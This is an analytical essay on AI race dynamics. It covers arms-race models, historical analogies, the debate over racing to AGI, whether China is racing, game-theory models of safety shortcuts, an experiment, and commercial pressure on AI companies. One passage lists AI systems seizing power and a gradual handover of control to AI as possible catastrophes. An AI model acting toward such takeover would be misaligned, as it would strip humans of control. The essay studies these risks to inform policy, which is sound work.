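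A project's commercial use gives rivals some reassurance. Jervis notes that a new railway or port alarms neighbours more when it has no commercial value, since only a military purpose can then explain it. A data centre that serves paying customers has an obvious innocent explanation, but a country preparing for conflict could build the same one, so its rivals learn little from seeing it.

AI capability is also hard to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but assessments of AI capability are imprecise and frequently wrong, according to Rendall and colleagues. Two rival governments may therefore each think they are losing. Jervis's most reassuring nuclear example is a world in which both sides rely on submarine-launched missiles. These missiles cannot easily destroy each other, so neither side needs to match the other's total. AI developers have no equivalent as long as each side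 thinks a sufficiently better model could defeat a worse one.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist, put the action-reaction idea into equations between the world wars. For two countries with identical habits, his model is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, and dx/dt is how fast the first country's level is changing. The term ky makes the first country build faster the more arms its rival has. The term −ax slows the buildup as the country's own arms grow, because large forces cost money and taxpayers tire of paying for them. The constant g stands for everything that makes the country build regardless of how much its rival has, such as ambition, old grievances or a powerful arms industry. Richardson's general version gives each country its own constants.

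Suppose that both countries have the same illustrative values for drag (a = 0.5), reaction (k = 0.3) and the constant (g = 1). Arms stop growing when drag offsets reaction and the constant together, so each country settles at g/(a − k) = 1/0.2 = 5. If neither country reacted to the other, k would be zero and each would settle at 1/0.5 = 2. If k were as large as a, arms would grow without limit.

The 5 units cannot be divided cleanly into 3 caused by fear of the rival and 2 caused by domestic motives, because each country's reaction to the other only amplifies pressure that already exists. If g were zero, both countries would disarm completely even though each still reacted to the other.

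Suppose that a treaty caps both sides at 4. The pressure to build is then 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 0.2, so both countries would build more if the cap disappeared. While it lasts, they have a reason to cheat or to put the effort into something the treaty does not cover. A tighter cap of 2 raises the pressure to 0.6. If better information or greater trust instead reduced k, the strength of each country's reaction to the other, from 0.3 to 0.25, both would settle at the same level as under the first cap, 4, but with no pressure to build more.

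Even if only the first country caps itself, at 4, the second settles at 4.4 instead of 5. The pressure on the first is then 0.32, higher than under the shared cap, because its rival is ahead.

The equations assume that each side knows what arms the other has. If both overestimate the other's arms by 50%, each reacts as if k were 0.45, and each side's arms settle at 20 instead of 5. If only one side overestimates, its arms settle at about 8.3 and its better-informed rival's at about 7.0. Because the rival's arms also rise above 5, the first side's mistaken fear then seems to be confirmed.

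Richardson fitted the model to the budgets of the two European alliances before 1914 and found a close match, though he used only a few annual figures. Jervis calls the match unsurprising given how sharply the alliances reacted to each other's budgets at the time. Later statistical studies of other rivalries have produced much less consistent results. Studies of American and Soviet spending often found that a country's own previous budget predicted its next one better than the rival's budget did, which fits the domestic structure model. There are clearer signs that India and Pakistan have reacted to each other's spending.

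These tests can't easily distinguish a reaction to a rival from coincidence. Two budgets may rise together because both economies are growing, or because both governments are responding to the same new weapon. Secrecy adds errors to the figures, and a government may respond to what it expects its rival to buy in five years' time. Even a good fit would be evidence about spending, which is only loosely related to how much testing a government skips.

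### The German bomb and the missile gap

In 1939, refugee physicists in the United States feared that Germany would be the first to build an atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission months before, and Germany had physicists who could pursue it. Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt, and fear of a German bomb became a central reason for the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. German scientists kept working on a reactor but never achieved a sustained chain reaction. Late in 1944, Allied investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing how little the Germans had achieved.

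Fear of a German bomb started the Manhattan Project, but other pressures kept it hurrying after that fear was gone. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left after learning that Germany had no bomb programme to speak of. Almost everyone else stayed, and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up than after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the war with Japan gave them another reason to hurry, and President Truman was about to meet Stalin.

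The Soviet Union did have a missile programme, but American fears of a "missile gap" in its favour were mistaken. After the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence analysts predicted that they could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the idea by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

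The United States nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country had more than it needed because it had planned for what the Soviet Union might build, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. Richardson's equations predict this kind of escalation when one side overestimates the other. But domestic interests also influenced the estimates. The US Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did.

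In both cases, Americans worked out what a capable rival could do and planned as if it would do it. That may be prudent when the opposite mistake could be fatal. A government that assumed in 1940 that Germany would not build a bomb would have been right only by luck. The two mistakes did not last equally long. Americans had evidence about Soviet missiles within four years because satellites could photograph launchers, but nobody can photograph a rival's progress in AI algorithms.

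### The argument for racing to AGI

The fear most often cited in American AI policy is that China will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and at least match the most competent humans in every kind of intellectual work. The paper defines "AGI Racing" as the view that an actor, usually the US government, should make its decisions about frontier AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A government that held this view would avoid any rule that slowed its own developers and try to slow those of its competitors.

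The view assumes that AGI will soon be feasible and that whoever has sole control of it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world. It also assumes that a country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other actor is already racing to build AGI or probably will.

Racers often accept that AGI could be dangerous but argue for hurrying anyway. They say that useful AI would bring cures and economic growth, and the sooner the better. They also argue that safety researchers learn more from powerful models than from weak ones, so slowing AI down might slow safety research too, and that recursive self-improvement could make a small lead decisive. Rendall and colleagues describe a further argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its systems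 safe, which a country under pressure cannot do.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoffs to show where they disagree with those who favour racing. The table gives the payoffs for one of two identical countries, and higher numbers are better. They warn that only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

| Rival's choice | Own choice | As racers see it | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize |
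|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Holds back | Race | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Races | Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the racers' version, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff when both race, because they think racers underestimate the dangers. They list five possible catastrophes: AI systems seizing power, people using obedient AI to seize it, a preventive war against a country about to win the race, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of control to AI. Making AI do what its owner wants would directly address only the first. The others require laws, agreements and changes in institutions, which take time however fast the technology moves.

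They also dispute the claim that racing does not harm safety research. Much of that research tries to detect when a model has become dangerous, which is of little use if the race then keeps everyone from stopping. Racing also shortens the time researchers have to work with each generation of models, by half if development goes twice as fast.

They then assign a lower payoff to racing alone, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. An AI at their hypothetical capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Well-resourced states can steal models from today's companies, and a state that expected to be dominated could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Rapid self-improvement might create a large enough gap, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would win.

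Supporters of racing can best reply that the rival may race regardless. Most of the dangers would then exist anyway, so joining the race would add little risk and could stop the rival from dominating. Even the final column of the table supports this, since racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government that thought its own choice had no effect on its rival should therefore race.

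Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing convinces the other side that it needs to race as well. If we treat their numbers as real quantities, holding back is better only if racing makes the rival at least one and a half times as likely to race. For example, if the rival has a 40 per cent chance of racing when left alone, racing would have to raise that above 60 per cent. If the chance is already more than two-thirds, no increase is large enough. The case against racing is therefore strongest when the rival is undecided. Their case would be much stronger if the payoff for racing alone were below 3, which the dangers they describe might justify.

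They decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, and call that certainty unrealistic. They recommend agreements that each side can verify and enforce, and they consider threats to disable a rival's most dangerous projects, though such threats could lead to war. They concede that without cooperation, and if the racers' assumptions hold, racing would be one of the few ways a country could protect itself.

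Aschenbrenner's argument about using a lead for safety has a different weakness. Rendall and colleagues point out that it depends on China not attacking before the United States wins, and on the American government actually using its lead for safety. The missile gap gives reason to doubt the second condition, because the United States kept building missiles after it learned that it was ahead.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

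Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story that China is racing to achieve superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He finds no support for it in Chinese public statements or the available evidence on investment.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's broadest plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI applications through industry, strengthen the economy and deal with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI, and China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made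 no concerted move to centralise control of the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state effort.

Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But these companies have much less money than their American rivals. Transformer compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu raised from investors and its stock market listing with the $13 billion Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and expect AGI to need a body that can act in the physical world.

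American analysts who expect a race can cite the 2017 plan from China's State Council, which set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would come to recognise the importance of AGI. Because this is a forecast about the party's future intentions, public documents from 2026 cannot refute it, and they would not reveal a secret programme.

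Some of the evidence that China isn't racing is weaker than it looks. The Chinese government hasn't centralised computing power, but this proves little, because neither has the American government, whose leaders say openly that they are racing. China's low spending may reflect American restrictions on advanced chips rather than a lack of desire to race. The people making the case also overlap. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*.

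*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. This does not reveal Chinese intentions, because a company seeking global dominance and a company trying to sell cheap software to factories would both want to close the gap.

On balance, the public evidence suggests that China's government wants to use AI widely and that some Chinese companies want AGI, but it gives little support to the idea that the state is leading a race to dominate the world through AGI. Chinese developers may still be in a hurry. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Transformer, says they are racing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. This competition could lead them to skip tests on a factory robot, for example, even if they had no plan to build a superintelligence.

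### Race talk in the United States

American leaders openly treat AI development as a race. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" President Trump declared in September 2026, adding that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Abiri cites such statements alongside those of AI companies, including OpenAI's warning to the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", which rests on the belief that a country has to give up safety rules to win.

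Companies have long used the same argument for many purposes. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI cited competition with China as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

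Companies cite competition with China to support opposite policies on chip exports. Anthropic wants tighter controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each company prefers the policy that suits its business or its existing beliefs, so fear of China cannot fully explain their positions. But a self-interested warning may still be sincere, and it may be true. Some of the officials who designed the Biden administration's export controls had studied catastrophic risks from AI and were not in the business of selling chips.

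Talk of a race with China has had some effect on policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Supporters said the ban was necessary to beat China, and Lawfare quotes an advertisement for it: "we can't let China get the upper hand". It is hard to tell whether the argument changed anyone's mind or only gave legislators a respectable reason for something they already wanted.

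There is a little evidence of the effect on China. Samm Sacks of the American think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's talk of a race for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. The security dilemma predicts this reaction, though this is one person's account.

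American behaviour does not consistently match the racing view. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world would be unlikely to let its main rival buy chips that help it get there. One explanation is that some officials don't expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Officials who think this way mainly fear losing customers to a rival. That gives them reason to hurry exports and construction, but much less reason to accept an unsafe model to reach AGI a few months earlier.

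## What game models and an experiment show about racing

The payoff table in the argument over AGI gives each country two choices, to race or to hold back. Real developers also have choices in between, such as testing a model for four weeks instead of eight, and what they choose depends partly on what they expect others to do. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to work out how much safety developers would give up. Unlike Richardson's equations, which take a country's reaction to its rival as given, game models derive that reaction from what each side wants.

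### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Several later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. For example, a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.3.

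The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

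The quantity µ sets how much teams differ in capability compared with what they can gain by skimping on precautions. If µ is 10, two teams typically differ by about 3 points, and a team gains only 1 point by dropping every precaution, so cutting corners seldom changes the winner. If µ is 0.1, the teams are nearly level, and a small cut in precautions can decide the race.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

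Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This changes the result only if the best of the other teams was ahead by less than ε. The chance of that is ε/µ however many teams there are, because the integral of (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ from 0 to µ is 1/µ. When it happens, the team swaps a rival's win, worth s(1 − e), for its own, worth s. It gains se each time, or ε × se/µ on average. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal:

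se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(ne)

Under the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, every team chooses complete safety if µ/(ne) is greater than 1. The formula describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Safety doesn't fall to zero because winning is worth less to a team the more likely its AI is to fail.

With two teams and both µ and e set to 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time and succeeds in half of those cases, so its chance of building an AI that works is 25 per cent. If one team cuts its safety to 0.4, it wins 59.5 per cent of the time, but its chance of success drops to 23.8 per cent. If it instead raises its safety to 0.6, its chance of success drops to 24.3 per cent. Each team would have a 50 per cent chance of success if both agreed on complete safety.

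With five teams, the safety level s falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety, so there is no risk, but this is the highest enmity at which they do so. At 0.6 the risk is 17 per cent, and adding a third team at 0.5 raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent. If µ is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams with full enmity choose s = 0.25 and the risk is 75 per cent, because a team that makes the same cut in safety now overtakes its rival twice as often.

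In this model, a team with no rival would choose full safety (s = 1), so any shortfall is due to haste. The model combines two of the proposed drivers, since µ depends on the technology and e depends on how the teams regard one another. It also suggests that leads as short as those in AI could be dangerous, because a rival may be able to overturn them with a modest cut in testing.

Armstrong and colleagues see little chance of changing µ, except by steering research towards methods that offer little reward for skimping on safety. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest encouraging teams to merge to reduce n.

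### What teams know about one another

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, better information can make a race more dangerous, and the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing. This is unexpected, because better information can also correct fears about a rival, as satellite photographs eventually did with American fears about Soviet missiles.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the stronger one leads by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under s − ∆. Overtaking is worth about s − ∆ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety level to ∆/e before overtaking becomes worthwhile. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1, a 90 per cent risk of disaster. Two teams that knew nothing about either side's capabilities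 would each choose 0.5.

Racing is also dangerous when each team knows only its own capability. A team that finds it is weak will probably lose if it is careful, so it gives up little by skimping on safety, and stronger teams have to take that into account. In equilibrium, with n teams and enmity e, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(ne − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and full enmity (e = 1), that is x/2.

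The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | µ | Enmity e | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but either of the other two conditions can be the most dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the main danger is a weak winner. This happens only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when µ is large. When all capabilities are known, the main danger is a close contest, which can happen even between strong teams. If teams know only their own capability, adding competitors can make the race safer because the winner is more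 likely to be strong. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 2.1 to 0.5 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the rule that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace it with one that leaves room for luck. They model two states, and if k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first wins with this probability:

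e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity. The number m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably a better score wins. A state that is 0.1 ahead has a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting safety improves the odds of winning by less. Luck also changes how openness affects safety. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety. The second effect is stronger only when decisiveness is high. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, open information becomes safer than private information once decisiveness (m) falls below about 6. Complete ignorance is still never worse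 than knowing one's own capability. But developers who publish benchmark scores can hardly return to complete ignorance, so the useful comparison is between openness and secrecy, and which is safer depends on how much luck there is in AI research.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical cases, including the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built, and American spending rose sharply. This fits the idea that decisive races are hastier, but the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have hurried the work anyway.

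They also compare the launch of Sputnik, which revealed a close contest and started the space race, with South Africa's nuclear programme. South Africa assembled its first bomb in secret in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Secrecy may have helped prevent one, but it also mattered that none of South Africa's neighbours had a bomb programme to speed up.

The missile gap fits the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues less well. They use it to show how a state that believes it is behind takes risks when capabilities are secret. But in their model, a state without information about its rival still knows the true range of possibilities and how likely each one is. The US Air Force's estimates were simply wrong, and the model doesn't allow for that kind of mistake.

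Another of their changes brings the model closer to commercial AI, where companies that are behind also release models that can do harm. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions. If the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's, two fully hostile states with µ = 1, no luck and no information choose a safety level of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent. Each state's precautions still reduce its chance of winning, but they now do only half as much to prevent a disaster when it wins.

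### Races in which developers can respond

In all these models, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot change it. AI companies, however, release several models a year and can speed up or slow down in response to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each continuously choose a speed between 0 and 1. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. When the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β.

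Whether the companies race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two companies that start level with safety cannot sustain a permanent slowdown, because either would gain by breaking away. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a company would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, both racing and moving in step with safety are equilibria. For example, if g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

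In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. For a hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that two level companies would each earn 16 per cent more by moving in step with safety than by racing. But a company that expects its rival to race whatever happens should race as well. In their example, a company with a small lead would lose about 1.5 per cent if it slowed down on its own until its rival caught up. Two companies can end up racing without being hostile or especially greedy, and a credible reason to expect restraint from each other could be enough to stop them.

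In this model, being able to see a rival's progress helps sustain a slowdown, which reverses the earlier lesson about information. A company that breaks an understanding to go slowly gains a head start until its rival notices, which may take months because companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle range, if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a slowdown lasts only if internal progress becomes visible soon enough. The lower the hazard, the sooner that has to happen. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest delay that still sustains a slowdown is about seven times as long when the hazard is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

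The two findings on information are compatible because they concern different situations. Learning that a rival is close behind gives people a reason to cut corners in a one-off contest, but in a continuing contest, seeing what the rival is doing also lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. A continuing contest better describes competition between AI companies, so the case for secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't easily apply to them. Armstrong and colleagues themselves conceded that secrecy can hinder trust and agreements.

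In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only because they fear a disaster that would ruin both of them. The risk of an accident that killed many people but left the industry profitable would not restrain either company. A leader that starts with capability far ahead of safety may also prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much.

### An experiment with 338 people

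Much of this theory has had no behavioural data to test it against. *To regulate or not* (2019), which The Anh Han co-wrote, gives the lack of data as its reason for modelling an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions did not mention AI. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won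 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a "setback", which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Someone in the 60 per cent group who played Unsafe in a third of the rounds and won would have a 20 per cent chance of a setback.

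Players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the average game length under the rules, a single Unsafe move against someone who always played Safe turned a tie into an outright win. Even in the 90 per cent group, that move carried only a 10 per cent chance of a setback. But both players could lose heavily if they always chose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, they could expect about 61 units each in the 10 per cent group, 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe.

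Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

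The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, after people did not behave as the original model predicted. This group played Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, more often than each of the other groups, and the differences were statistically significant in simple comparisons. They disappeared once the analysis allowed for earlier moves, age, sex, nationality and taste for risk. The groups also played at different times between June 2024 and July 2025, so people were not randomly assigned to a level of risk. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the 10 per cent group but 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group, and the groups may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded.

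Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not planned to test, using 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In their fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 per cent of the time.

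Being behind also raised the odds of an Unsafe move, though the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step behind raised those odds by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out the player's first move. When the player had just played Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimate was that being behind lowered the odds.

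Even the factor of 1.8 for the response to a rival is uncertain. Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the analysis they had registered in advance for the question about risk, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play. In that analysis, the odds of an Unsafe move were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, and the result fell just short of statistical significance. This may understate the response, because two players who copy each other will end up with a shared level of Unsafe play. They warn against reading their estimates as the effect of one move on the next, since each move depends on everything that came before.

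To explain the pattern, the researchers built a simulation in which players follow one of four rules: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, or start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move. When success strongly influences which rules spread, always playing Unsafe does best at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, starting Unsafe and then copying does best at 60 per cent, and starting Safe and then copying does best at 90 per cent. But in the version that best fits the participants' behaviour, players switch rules almost regardless of how well each one performs, which gives little support to the idea that people had worked out the best way to race.

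If people copy their rivals, they copy restraint as well as haste. A pair that starts by playing Safe may keep playing it, which is close to the conditional restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. Copying would also make the opening moves important. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round did tend to choose it more often later, though the link was weak once the analysis included the rival's moves.

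Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but their experiment did not vary the pressure: every participant had a rival, and the prize was always the same. Including participants who played alone or for a shared prize would have shown whether people take fewer risks without a competitor. Participants may have made some of their Unsafe choices because Unsafe paid more in every round, rather than because they had a rival.

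### From games to real companies and states

Nobody has measured µ or e for OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese government, so the risks in these models are not forecasts. The results are also very sensitive to both values. For two fully hostile teams that know nothing, raising µ from 0.5 to 2 cuts the risk of disaster from 75 per cent to zero. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, but it assumes that a country that races has a safety level of 0.85. If racing is much safer or more dangerous than that, the conclusion may not hold.

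Most of the models also have two similar players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two equals, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. It also assumes that everyone learns about safety at the same fixed rate. In practice a company can hire more safety researchers, or publish what it learns so that its rivals can use it. A leader that shared a good testing method might make the whole race safer without slowing down, which is impossible in a model where every gain in safety requires slowing down.

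Precautions don't always slow a company down. A test that finds a serious fault before release can save weeks of repairs, and skipping a test may save no time if the company is still waiting for chips. To apply the models, we would need to know how many days a company gains by dropping a particular check, which probably differs from one check to the next.

A bigger difficulty for explaining haste is that each team in these models is a single decision-maker pressured only by its rivals. The V-22 programme cut its tests to meet a funding deadline, but a model of this kind would have predicted complete safety because the programme had no competitor. These models can show how rivalry could cause haste, but they cannot measure how much of a real company's haste comes from rivals rather than from investors, managers or official strategy.

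The experiment has a similar gap. Its participants spent about 20 minutes playing for a £2 prize, with no colleagues, regulators or reputation to consider. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everyone. An executive deciding whether to delay a launch has far more at stake, but also has safety staff and lawyers who can object. It is hard to say whether these differences make executives more or less likely than participants to match a rival's risks.

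Company records could help show whether companies respond to rivals as the participants seemed to. If they do, they should test new models for less time after a competitor's launch than they had planned. Checking this would require the planned and actual testing periods for many models and the reason for each change, because a company may also shorten its tests when early results are good.

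## Commercial and organisational pressure inside AI companies

Unlike the teams in the game models, real AI companies have investors who expect growth, suppliers who expect payment and customers who can leave. These pressures could shorten testing as follows. High valuations and long computing contracts oblige a company to earn much more each year. New models bring in most of the revenue, so managers want to release them early, and testers get only the time that remains. Anthropic's share prospectus gives unusually detailed support for the financial part of this account. The evidence on testing comes mainly from unnamed employees and outside testers, and most of it concerns OpenAI.

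### Investors and computing contracts

A company must publish a prospectus describing its finances and the risks to its business before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, puts the company's value on its first day of trading at around $2 trillion.

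Before Anthropic's listing, shareholders hoped for a valuation of more than $2 trillion, based on a forecast of $190–200 billion in revenue for 2028, as Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). At that rate, it would take in about $68 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow almost threefold to meet the forecast. Investors can also change their minds quickly. Saini and Wang (2026), in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, report that some cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some of its results at an investor event.

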